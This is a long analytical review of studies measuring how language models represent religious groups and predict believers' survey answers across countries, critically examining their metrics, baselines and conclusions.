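Llama 3.2 in Taiwan has a nearly perfect representativeness score and a divergence close to the worst possible. Measures often disagree, but they can't disagree this much about the same questions. Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits, is never larger than the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A divergence of 0.81 therefore means that at least 81% of answers have to move. Each of them moves at least one step, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.81, and

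R ≤ 1 − 0.81 / (N − 1)

With five options, R cannot exceed about 0.80. A score of 0.95 would require questions with at least 18 options. Even if the paper's figures are square roots of the divergence, the maximum with five options is only about 0.84.

The most likely explanation is that the columns describe different questions. Shankar and colleagues wrote that the open-weight models scored above 0.91 on non-religious prompts, while their chart shows divergences on religion-related items. If so, Llama 3.2 did badly on the religion questions for Taiwan, but we can't tell whether religion was the reason without knowing its divergence on other subjects. A model with only 1 billion parameters might do just as badly on any subject, for instance by favoring whichever option comes first.

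These results suggest that GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had at most a modest weakness on questions that mention religion. They don't support the claim that the models consistently failed on such questions.

### Asking in the local language

Switching from English to the local language lowered Jensen-Shannon divergence in all three cases above, by about a third for Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka and by less than a tenth for Llama 3.2 in Taiwan. Hellinger distance hardly changed. Each case pairs a different model with a different country, so we can't tell whether the largest improvement, Gemma's, came from the model, the language or the Sri Lankan questions.

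Shankar and colleagues report in their results that local languages "consistently" reduce the problem, but write in their discussion that the gaps sometimes grow when the prompt is in a local language. The cases they tabulated support only the first claim. Even so, Llama's answers in Chinese were still very far from those of Taiwanese adults. This fits the argument in *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) that being able to communicate in a language doesn't guarantee that a model represents the culture of its speakers.

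### Negative scenarios about Indian minorities

Shankar and colleagues also used the IndiBias benchmark to look for stereotypes. They gave GPT-4o-Mini pairs of scenarios about Indian religious groups and had it choose the more plausible one. They then converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. Each group received one rating for negative scenarios and one for positive scenarios, and the difference shows which kind the model judged more plausible for that group.

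The difference was +28.9 for Shia Muslims, +23.3 for Sunni Muslims, +16.8 for Jains and +16.5 for Parsis, which means that the negative scenarios seemed more plausible for these groups. It was −13.0 for Hindus. The contrast between Hindus and Muslims is worrying in a country where relations between the two are often tense. But the scores don't show a general bias against minorities, because they were also negative for Sikhs (−9.3), Christians (−5.0), Sufis (−10.1) and Bohra Muslims (−1.2). The scores for Sufis and Bohra Muslims differ sharply from those for other Muslims.

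It is also hard to know how large these differences are. In chess, a player with a 29-point rating lead wins about 54% of the time, a slight edge. The negative and positive ratings come from separate contests, so the chess comparison is only a rough guide. The researchers published no margins of error and used GPT-4o-Mini both to write the prompts and to judge them.

GPT-4o-Mini did much better on another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. When asked to choose the more socially acceptable sentence, it picked the less stereotyped one about 92% of the time across six languages, compared with about 68% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A model can evidently identify which statements about a religion are acceptable and still pick the unflattering ones as more plausible. Plausibility judgments are probably more relevant to simulation, since a synthetic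 respondent has to estimate what people are like.

### Which respondents a model resembles

A year earlier, most of the same researchers had tried a different approach in *Sometimes the Model doth preach* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2025). They recorded the most likely answers of ten open-weight models to Pew's Asian surveys in English. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For each model, the researchers then found the real respondents whose answers differed from the model's on the fewest questions, keeping the nearest 1,000 people in India and the nearest 100 elsewhere. The most common traits among those people became the model's profile.

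In India, nearly every model's answers fit the profile of a married Hindu man aged 35 to 44 from the rural north, with a high-school education. In Indonesia and Malaysia, the respondents whose answers were closest to the models' were mostly Muslim, and in Thailand they were mostly aged 45 to 59. Shankar and colleagues saw the similarity between models as a sign that they might promote a single dominant worldview.

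But much of this profile would appear whatever the model answered. About four in five Indian adults are Hindu, so Hindus will be the largest group among almost any 1,000 Indian respondents. The researchers attributed the female profile in Vietnam to the larger number of women in that sample, and they warned that sampling biases carry over into the profiles. A better test would be whether Hindus are more common among the nearest 1,000 than in the whole survey.

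South Korea is more informative. The respondents there whose answers were closest to the models' were mostly Buddhists over 60. Most South Koreans in the survey had no religion, so sample size can't explain this result. These small models, at least, did not default to a secular perspective in South Korea.

### Religion in ordinary advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot how to get over a divorce or whether to forgive a brother than to give it a multiple-choice survey. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether results from multiple-choice questions carry over to such conversations. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* studied conversations of this kind in May 2026 by putting 150 questions to 27 much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the questions came from real chats with ChatGPT, and the rest came from faith communities and researchers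 at religious universities. None of the questions mentioned religion directly.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers leniently, giving full credit for any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader. Only about 8% of answers earned it. For comparison, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions on whether they would expect religion to come up in an answer. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, they expected it 59% of the time for questions about grief and loss, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. For family, parenting and forgiveness, the figures were 55% and 10%, and for ethics 45% and 5%.

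The size of this gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They began with 343 and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most, so the gap on a typical question must be smaller. They had also used models to filter the real chats for questions where a strong answer should include religion. A more useful result is that, across all 343 questions, the correlation between how strongly people expected religion and how much models brought it up was only 0.26. So besides rarely mentioning religion, models were poor at identifying the questions where people would expect it.

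The human ratings also need careful interpretation because participants had to imagine a conversation "between two ordinary people", not one with a chatbot. The average rating was about 3 ("maybe") on a scale of 1 to 5. Participants who were more religious gave higher ratings, and all participants lived in the United States, so the results don't show what a user in Jakarta or Lagos would expect.

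The automated scoring also seems to have missed some borderline cases. The researchers printed GPT-5.4's reply to someone who felt they had made many mistakes in the past year as an example of an answer with no religious content. But the reply ends by suggesting a therapist, counselor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor. A spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader, so the answer could have earned full credit.

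The paper's results don't consistently support its best-known claim, that models bring up religion for abstract questions about death and meaning but not for practical ones about grief or marriage. Grief is among the lowest-scoring topics in one part of the paper, but among the highest in another, where meaning and purpose are among the lowest. The figures in Axios match the second version. We can be fairly confident that these models rarely mention religion in everyday advice, but not about which topics they mention it on most.

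### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* tested how 20 models respond when a user brings up religion. The user in each prompt had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The prompts covered all 182 possible changes among 14 categories, including atheist and agnostic, which produced 3,640 replies. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). Six people also scored a sample of 28 replies, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-5.4's.

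All 20 models encouraged people to join the Catholic faith more than to leave it, and all 20 did the reverse for the Jehovah's Witnesses. A model that treated religions alike would encourage joining each one about as much as leaving it. On average, the models also favored the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism. In one reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about failed prophecies and the psychological harm of leaving.

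Models disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Buddhism is close to neutral on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and others disfavored it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, while the other companies' models tended to encourage it. The researchers took these differences as a sign that companies' later training matters, not just the text models first learn from.

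The researchers declined to call every difference in treatment a bias because a sensible human adviser might also respond differently to different changes of religion. Some religions don't seek converts, and some demand much more of their members or make it hard to leave. But these differences between religions can't easily explain why models disagree about Buddhism, since the religion is the same whichever model the user asks.

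The results also complicate the idea that models are secular by default. Models encouraged people to leave atheism and agnosticism more than to join them, which put both among the least favored categories. A model can leave religion out of advice about grief and still give more encouragement to an atheist considering Sikhism than to a Sikh considering atheism.

### Whether silence about religion is neutral

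The omission study argues that secularism is not necessarily neutral. At least three-quarters of the world's population identifies with a religion, and many of those people turn to it when someone dies or a marriage fails. A chatbot that suggests a friend or a therapist, but never a priest or an imam, favors secular help. In a statement that Axios quoted, John Paul Kimes, a priest and Notre Dame professor who worked on the study, said that excluding religious voices "impoverishes rather than enriches humanity".

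Omitting religion from an answer does not by itself show bias, however, because every answer leaves out most of what it could include. Users who want religious advice can ask for it, and someone who has left a strict church may not welcome a suggestion to pray. The researchers accept that too much religion could feel like proselytizing. Their own conversion study gives another reason for caution, because if models favor some religions once the subject comes up, raising it more often would give those preferences more influence.

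Neither side is right about every question. One of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?", and the researchers fault GPT-5.4 for answering 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation narratives. This seems a weak example, because the answer is correct and complete. Their case is much stronger when someone wants to make up for past wrongs, since confession and repentance are well-developed practices for doing so. Their proposed remedy is also modest. A model could mention clergy or prayer as one option among several, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective.

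The silence about religion doesn't appear to be a stated policy. The researchers found that the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' models should behave, barely mention it.

### Why default answers are a poor guide to simulation

A low score for default answers may only mean that countries differ from each other. When the prompt doesn't name a country, a model gives the same answer to an English question whichever population the researcher compares it with. Pew's 2024 survey found that belief in God was 100% in Indonesia and 60% in Thailand. A single answer distribution can score at most 0.80 on average against those two countries, even if the model has learned both figures exactly.

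A model whose default answers are close to a population's values can still simulate that population poorly when given a persona. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordanian values fell from 4.10 to 0.36. When they told it to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finnish values rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so it simulated Jordanians much better than Finns even though its default answers were far closer to Finland. GPT-4o may have exaggerated what is distinctive about Finns, but the distances alone aren't enough to tell.

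Default answers matter more when a persona has little effect. Santurkar and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt made most models match that group better, but mostly by a similar amount for every group, so the original gaps between groups remained. Shankar and colleagues (2025) told two 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 to answer as members of different Indian religions. When the persona was Muslim, the models used Arabic greetings and honorifics in their explanations, but the opinions they gave hardly changed.

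## How accurately models predict people of different religions and countries

A more direct test of simulation is to give a model the traits of a real survey respondent and compare its answer with what that person said. Models usually beat chance on this test, but they predict some religious groups less accurately than others. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from errors in the models, because people in some groups disagree with each other more, which makes them harder to predict by any method.

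### Eight religious groups and nine regions

*LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, by Enzo Sinacola, Arnault Pachot and Thierry Petit, has the most detailed comparison of religious groups. They used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 94,278 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. The models received up to 35 facts about each person, including age, education, religion, marital status and country, and predicted the person's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, for which random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers tested the models on 384 people from each of eight religious groups and nine regions.

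| Religious group | Accuracy | Region | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Catholic | 66.0% | Europe | 67.6% |
| Non-religious | 65.2% | Latin America | 66.5% |
| Evangelical | 64.7% | North America | 65.4% |
| Eastern Orthodox | 63.2% | East Asia | 62.6% |
| Protestant | 62.2% | Sub-Saharan Africa | 59.3% |
| Hindu | 61.0% | North Africa | 55.9% |
| Buddhist | 56.0% | Southeast Asia | 55.6% |
| Muslim | 55.1% | South Asia | 54.5% |
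| | | Middle East | 54.0% |

The models predicted Latin Americans slightly better than North Americans, and their accuracy for East Asians was closer to their accuracy for North Americans than to their accuracy for Southeast Asians. They predicted Hindus and Protestants with nearly the same accuracy. The gap is therefore not simply between the West and everyone else. The models also predicted non-religious people about as accurately as Catholics and Evangelicals, so religious people were not harder to predict in general.

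The 30 questions covered opinions of many kinds, so these figures, including the 55.1% for Muslims, don't measure how well the models predicted religious beliefs in particular.

Religion and region also overlap heavily in this data. Sinacola and colleagues built each regional sample from particular ethnic groups. The Middle East sample consists of Persians in Iran and Arabs in Iraq, and the South Asia sample consists of Punjabis in Pakistan and Bengalis in Bangladesh, with nobody from India. Nearly everyone in these two samples is probably Muslim, so the low scores for Muslims and for these regions may be the same result counted twice. Comparing Muslims and Christians within Nigeria, for instance, would help separate the effects of religion and region, as would narrower personas such as "Chinese, Buddhist", which *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) used.

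The American test by Taday Morocho and colleagues holds the country constant. With a persona, Llama-2-13B matched 37.2% of Catholics' answers, 36.9% of Protestants' and 35.6% of Muslims'. The gap between Catholics and Muslims was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 10.9 in the worldwide data. This is only weak evidence that the country matters more than the religion, because there were just 16 Muslims, most questions had more than two options, and the persona barely affected the model's answers.

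The breakdown by religion lists 1,068 of about 2,350 Americans as atheists, which is far too many for the United States. The label probably covers everyone who reported no religion. If the personas used the same word, the models were answering as atheists for many people who believe in God. The persona also changed accuracy most in the smallest groups. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 32.8% to 37.1% for the 15 Orthodox Christians and lowered it from 40.9% to 38.3% for the 27 Buddhists.

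### Small models, large models and an older method

Sinacola and colleagues averaged their group results over five small models: Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, a modified version of each, and Mistral-7B. On a general sample of 384 people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for Llama3-8B and 63% for Mistral-7B. The researchers did not test the two stronger models on each religious group. The accuracy gap between Catholics and Muslims might have been much smaller for those models, and smaller still for a late-2026 model.

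For comparison, the researchers also trained a separate random forest on human answers to each question. Random forests are an older machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. When trained on 1% of the survey, or roughly 940 people (15 per country), the forests averaged 71.6%. The average rose to 73.4% with 5% of the survey and 74.9% with 95%.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as a method given 940 people's answers to the same questions. That makes them useful when no survey exists, although their training text may well have included published results from the World Values Survey. But 940 interviews is a single modest survey, and anyone who had one could use a method that runs on an ordinary computer to match the best language models tested. Language models did worse in a later benchmark, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), where every model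 scored 13.9 to 21.8 points below a simple demographic baseline on World Values Survey questions.

The forests also give a rough limit on how well the traits can predict people's answers. Training on about 90,000 people instead of about 940 added just over three points, so any method using these 35 traits probably can't get much past 75%. Most of the gap between GPT-4o's 71% and a perfect score exists because people with the same age, religion and country give different answers.

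### Models with fewer restrictions

The modified versions of Llama were "Dolphin" models, which their developer fine-tuned to be uncensored. Sinacola and colleagues suspected that the original models' safety training made them worse at predicting some groups, and they found some support for this. Dolphin-Llama3-8B was about five points more accurate than Llama3-8B on average. It gained more where the original had done badly:

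| Group | Llama3-8B | Dolphin-Llama3-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 67.1% | 69.3% | 2.2 |
| Southeast Asia | 52.0% | 59.4% | 7.4 |
| Roman Catholic | 65.4% | 70.0% | 4.6 |
| Buddhist | 53.0% | 59.0% | 6.0 |

The paper's results contradict its conclusion that removing censorship "consistently improves predictive accuracy". On the general sample, the Dolphin version of Mistral-7B was right 53% of the time and the original 63%, a loss twice as large as the average gain for Llama3. For Llama3.1, the gain was less than two points. Dolphin models are also trained further on a different set of examples, so even the Llama3 gain may not have come from removing the restrictions. It is reasonable to conclude that safety training can affect these predictions, but not that removing it generally helps.

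### When one group is harder to predict than another

Suppose that on a typical yes-or-no question Catholics split 80 to 20 and Buddhists split 60 to 40. A model has the exact split for each group but no information that distinguishes one Catholic from another or one Buddhist from another. Its most accurate strategy is to predict the group's majority answer every time, which is right for 80% of Catholics and 60% of Buddhists. A reader who saw only those two accuracy figures would conclude that the model had much better information about Catholics, although it had the exact split for both groups.

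The usual remedy is to compare the model with a baseline for the same group. If A is the model's accuracy and B is the accuracy of always giving that group's majority answer, then

skill = (A − B) / (1 − B)

is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. A model that scored 82% for Catholics and 64% for Buddhists in this example would have a skill of 0.02/0.20 for Catholics and 0.04/0.40 for Buddhists, or 10% in both cases, despite an 18-point gap in accuracy.

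Sinacola and colleagues did not publish a majority baseline for each religion, so we can't calculate skill from their results. The real gap between Catholics and Muslims could be smaller or larger than 10.9 points, but differences in how hard the two groups are to predict probably don't explain all of it. On yes-or-no questions, always giving the group's majority answer can't score below 50%, and it scores close to 50% only if the group is almost evenly divided on nearly everything. Muslims aren't evenly divided on some of the survey's yes-or-no questions, such as belief in God, which is close to universal in Indonesia and Turkey. An average of 55.1% suggests that the small models were wrong about the majority's answer on a fair number of questions.

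If a benchmark consisted mainly of questions about God, heaven and hell, the order could reverse. Muslims might well be the easiest group to predict, and secular Europeans, who disagree among themselves about these things, might be the hardest.

### Religion compared with other subjects

The *SocioBench* benchmark (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test whether religion is harder for models to predict than other subjects. It draws on the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries and changes its subject every year. The full dataset covers ten subjects and has 481,629 respondents from more than 30 countries, with more than 40 traits for each person. Most of the tests used a sample of 5,000 people, 500 for each subject. The religion part, from the 2018 survey, has 59 questions and covers 30 countries.

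A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the respondent's exact answer. Across all ten subjects, the models averaged between 33% and 39%, compared with 22% for random guessing. The best were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which all averaged between 38% and 39%. Larger models were somewhat more accurate. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose from 33.4% with 7 billion parameters to 37.2% with 72 billion. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

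Religion was one of the easier subjects to predict. Llama-3.3-70B matched 41.3% of the answers on religion, second only to 44.0% on citizenship. But the citizenship questions had fewer options, so random guessing would have matched 25.9% of those answers, compared with 20.8% on religion. The model's gain over chance was about 20 points on religion, the largest of the ten subjects, and about 18 on citizenship. GPT-4o's largest gain over chance was also on religion.

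This result is some evidence against the expectation that models are especially bad at religion, but a gain over chance doesn't correct for how lopsided people's answers are. The traits in the prompt also include religious affiliation. Knowing that someone is Catholic helps a good deal in predicting their answers to questions about God, while no trait is as informative for most questions about health care.

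The researchers also compared continents, using models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT families. On both religion and social inequality, accuracy was generally lower for African respondents than for those in Europe, North America and Oceania, and the differences between continents were statistically significant for every model. But 500 people from 30 countries is about 17 per country, so the African figure for religion must rest on few people. The comparison also lacks a majority baseline for each continent. The lower accuracy for African respondents is consistent with the low scores for much of Africa in the World Values Survey test, and with the weaker match that *Beyond WEIRD* found in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

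### Traits or earlier opinions

A persona prompt normally describes who someone is, but a researcher who has already interviewed that person could instead give the model their other opinions. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of information using votes that 5,775 Debate.org users cast between 2007 and 2018 on propositions such as "There is a god." The researchers gave the models the earliest 80% of each user's votes as context and tested the models on the rest. They removed any earlier opinion that was too similar to one they were testing.

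The researchers tested nine open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in four ways: with no information about the user, with the user's traits, with the user's earlier opinions, and with both traits and opinions. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which averages how well a model identifies people who agree and how well it identifies people who disagree, so a model that always predicts agreement scores poorly. Guessing would score about 50.

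| Subject | No information | Traits | Earlier opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| All 23 subjects | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

The models predicted opinions on religion better than those on any other subject. For religion, knowing people's traits helped about as much as knowing their earlier opinions. Traits helped slightly more on average across the models, but when the researchers combined the nine models' predictions by vote, predictions from earlier opinions scored 69.6, those from traits 67.8, and those from both 72.1. For sports, traits helped little and earlier opinions helped more.

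Malone and colleagues infer that religious and political beliefs are closely tied to social identity. They may be right, but their result is less surprising because the traits given to the model include the user's "religious ideology". In the paper's example, the model is told that a 23-year-old man is agnostic and has to predict whether he thinks the creation of the universe requires a God. It described him as an atheist and predicted that he would disagree. This task is closer to restating a known belief than to inferring one from someone's background. A fairer test of background would leave out the religious label and measure how well age, education, ethnicity and income predict beliefs.

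Debate.org users are also unusual, since someone who votes on debates about God probably has firmer and more consistent views than most believers do. If ordinary believers' answers are as loosely related as they were in the study of the dead grandmother, their earlier opinions should be less useful for predicting their other views than those of Debate.org users.

*Necessary for What?*, by Wang and colleagues, suggests that demographic traits add little once a model has a respondent's earlier opinions. They gave each model, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight models, eight of a respondent's answers to other questions. Adding up to 15 demographic facts barely improved predictions of individual answers. Their two American surveys were not about religion, though, and on that subject Malone and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit of 3.4 points from adding traits.

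### Answers in a person's own words

All of these tests use fixed answer options. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) instead asked people in Bangladesh and language models to explain their views. A sociologist wrote 100 questions on politics, gender and religion. The religious questions covered topics such as secularism, land disputes and communal violence. Seven models answered as a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian and a Buddhist, as a man and a woman, and as supporters of the country's two main parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. People from each group answered the same questions.

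Three Bangladeshi annotators then judged every answer, and the paper's "accuracy" is the share of answers that most of them fully agreed with. Because this is a rating of quality, we can't compare it with the accuracy figures from surveys. People's answers scored about 87%. GPT-5 scored 61.7%, GPT-4.1 56.9%, Grok 3 55.5% and the weakest model, Jamba 1.5 Large, 37.3%.

Religion was the hardest of the three subjects. People scored between 75% and 86% on it. The highest model score was 66.7%, reached by GPT-5 as a Christian and Grok 3 as a Hindu. No model scored above 53.3% as a Muslim, although most Bangladeshis are Muslims. Scores for the Buddhist persona were generally the lowest, down to 26.7% for Jamba. But there were only 30 questions on religion, so the difference between 53.3% and 66.7% is at most four answers, and the order of the religions could easily change with another set of questions.

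The models' answers were also more cheerful than people's. On a scale of 1 to 9 for the happiness of their words, the models averaged 5.99 and people 5.60. The models wrote more often of harmony, freedom and rights, and less often of violence, corruption and failure. A pleasant answer to a question about communal violence may leave out a believer's grievance. In the paper's example, a BNP supporter accuses the Awami League of deliberately distorting the history of independence, while GPT-5, playing a BNP supporter, says that the war was the work of millions of Bengalis.

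The same example raises a doubt about the scoring. When GPT-5 played an Awami League supporter, it made nearly all the human supporter's points in equally partisan terms. The annotators fully agreed with the human answer but only partly with GPT-5's, so they may have been reacting to style as much as to content. The study is good evidence that these models sounded less like Bangladeshis than the human respondents did, but weaker evidence that they got people's opinions wrong.

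### How an average can be right when the individuals are wrong

Some of the best results come from Chile. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) gave models the profiles of 1,482 people whom a Chilean polling program had interviewed face to face in 2024. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94.0% of individual answers about trust in political parties. The two GPT models matched 89.3% of answers about trust in Congress. The researchers called this performance excellent.

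Three different models have exactly the same score, which is suspicious. They almost certainly predicted the same answer for every Chilean. If a model always predicts the most common answer, and a share p of people gave that answer, its accuracy is p. Its precision (how often each predicted answer is right, averaged in proportion to how many people chose each option) is p × p, because the model never predicts the other options. The reported figures fit this pattern to within rounding. For trust in parties, accuracy is 0.940 and precision is 0.883, and for Congress they are 0.893 and 0.797.

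That is still a limited success, since it required knowing that Chileans overwhelmingly distrust their political parties. But the models did not distinguish one respondent from another, and they did much worse on questions that divided opinion. On the state of the national economy, 13 models matched between 44% and 55% of answers. The survey's only question about religion, on trust in the Catholic Church, does not appear in any of the 15 best-matched pairs of model and question.

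The Chilean models got individuals right by ignoring differences between them. Conversely, a model can be wrong about many individuals but right about the total. For example, if 60 out of 100 Thais believed in God, a model might mistake 20 of the believers for unbelievers and 20 of the 40 unbelievers for believers. It would be wrong about 40 people, but its total of 60 believers would still be correct because the equal numbers of errors in each direction cancel out.

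Experiments show that a model's accuracy on individuals is only loosely connected to how well it matches the overall distribution of answers. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models progressively more of each respondent's traits. They measured individual accuracy and total variation distance, which is the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the overall distribution to match. One of their four tasks used the religion questions from SocioBench. The first eighth of the traits raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on religion by less than 3%, in relative terms, but cut the distance by more than half. For Qwen3-235B, a later batch of traits raised accuracy by about 3% but increased the distance by 20%. Across all the steps they tabulated, accuracy and distributional match moved in opposite directions 26% of the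 time.

Describing individuals in more detail did not always improve predictions either. GPT-4.1's accuracy on religion rose steadily as the researchers added traits, but Gemini-2.5-Pro's tended to fall. Simulating more people stopped improving the match to the population after about 50 to 100 synthetic respondents, whereas a sample of real people keeps getting closer to the population as it grows. A larger synthetic sample averages out random errors but not errors that most of the respondents share.

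In *Necessary for What?*, Wang and colleagues found that adding a respondent's own demographic record improved open-weight models' estimates for the whole population. Most of that improvement remained when they replaced the record with one from an unrelated person in the US census, or with an invented persona. The models needed a realistic mix of people, but it hardly mattered whether each description belonged to the person whose answers they were predicting.

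In research on religion, errors about different groups can cancel out, leaving an accurate national figure but inaccurate figures for particular groups. In Sri Lanka, 62% of all adults believe in reincarnation, but only 17% of Muslims do. A synthetic sample in which 62% of every group believed in it would match the national figure but overstate belief among Muslims by 45 points.

The strongest recent models can often avoid such a crude error, at least in Europe. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between demographic groups and national averages that were too large to be sampling noise. The models got the direction right for 79% to 83% of them, counting a prediction of no difference as half right, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. When they predicted a difference, its direction was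 right 87% to 88% of the time. However, this test doesn't measure whether the size of a predicted difference is right, so a model that put belief in reincarnation among Sri Lankan Muslims at 61% would pass it.

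## How simulated groups exaggerate or erase human differences

A model can get the direction of every group difference right and still describe the groups badly. If a country has two religious groups of equal size, 60% of the first and 40% of the second might believe, for example, that the dead can hear prayers. A model that estimates 95% and 5% correctly identifies which group is more likely to hold the belief, and it also gets the national figure of 50% right. But it makes two groups whose views overlap a great deal look like near-opposites.

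To measure the exaggeration, researchers often calculate how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. The usual statistic is eta-squared:

η² = variance between groups / total variance

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, each human group is 0.10 away from the national share of 0.50, so the variance between groups is 0.10², or 0.01. The total variance of the answers is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so religion explains 0.01/0.25 = 4% of it, a share called eta-squared. In the model's answers, each group is 0.45 away, and religion explains 0.45²/0.25 = 81%. The model's gap between groups is 4.5 times as large as the human one, but its eta-squared is about 20 times as large, because eta-squared depends on the square of the gap. Two papers can therefore give very different figures for the same exaggeration if one reports the gap and the other reports eta-squared.

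### Variety, differences and coherence

The model in this example exaggerates the difference between the groups and leaves too little variety within each of them. On a question with more options, a model can make the second mistake without the first. Suppose two groups average 6 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5. Religion then explains about 4% of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.5, religion explains 50%. By this measure, the model has produced a caricature even though the gap between the groups is correct, because members of each group now give nearly the same answer.

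A model can also understate or reverse the difference between groups. Giving 50% for both religious groups would erase the difference, and giving 40% and 60% would reverse it, but neither error would show in the national total.

Models can also correlate beliefs more strongly than real people do. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second believe another claim, that curses can harm people, and that within each group this belief is unrelated to belief in prayers to the dead. In the first group, 36% of people hold both beliefs, 16% hold neither and 48% hold exactly one. A model could instead have the same 60% endorse both claims and the other 40% reject both. The percentage for each claim would be correct, but nobody in the synthetic sample would believe in prayers to the dead and not in curses. This matters for religion because real believers are often inconsistent, as the answers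 about the dead grandmother showed.

### The July 2026 benchmark

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng, measured both accuracy and exaggeration. The researchers used 10 questions from the GSS and 16 from the WVS, whose respondents came from 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, prompting the models for a single answer in one format and a probability for each option in another. The WVS personas included country, age group, sex, education and urban or rural residence, but not religion.

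For comparison, they built a lookup table from half of the survey's respondents. It gives the most common answer among people of the same country, education and age group, or of the same country if there are too few of them. The table matched 38.8% of people's exact answers to the WVS questions. With single answers, every model did much worse:

| Model | Accuracy on WVS | Points below the lookup table |
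|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 20.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 21.8 |

All these figures are low partly because 11 of the 16 questions have ten options. On the American questions, the best model roughly tied with the table, at 58.9%.

Exact matching favors a table that always gives the most likely answer, so the researchers also scored the probabilities. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than the table on log-loss, which penalizes a low probability on the person's real answer (1.88 against 1.85), and more clearly worse on Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities (0.81 against 0.74). Asking Sonnet for probabilities instead of single answers cut its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answer distribution from 0.274 to 0.037. So Sonnet could estimate the spread of a population's answers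 fairly well, but its single answers did not reproduce that spread.

The way questions were asked also affected the output. When asked for probabilities on the World Values Survey questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave unusable output 85% of the time. In a spot check on the same survey, reversing the order of the options changed 14% of Sonnet's single answers and 23% of Haiku's.

The most striking exaggerations involve American politics. One question in the General Social Survey is whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to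 24% across seven political categories.

The WVS has similar cases. People with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points. Across all comparisons, Sonnet's median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the human median on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. Sonnet also got the highest group wrong in 72% of WVS comparisons.

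Small samples probably inflate some of these results. The models answered each question for about 90 to 100 simulated people, whereas the human figures came from the full surveys. In a small sample, chance differences between groups make group membership seem to explain more of the variation in answers than it does. If n people fall into k groups that don't really differ, the expected share of variation explained is (k − 1)/(n − 1). For seven political categories and 99 people, that is about 6%, which is small compared with 60%. But the median excess over the human share on the American questions was only 3 to 10 points, depending on the model and prompt, so chance may explain much of it.

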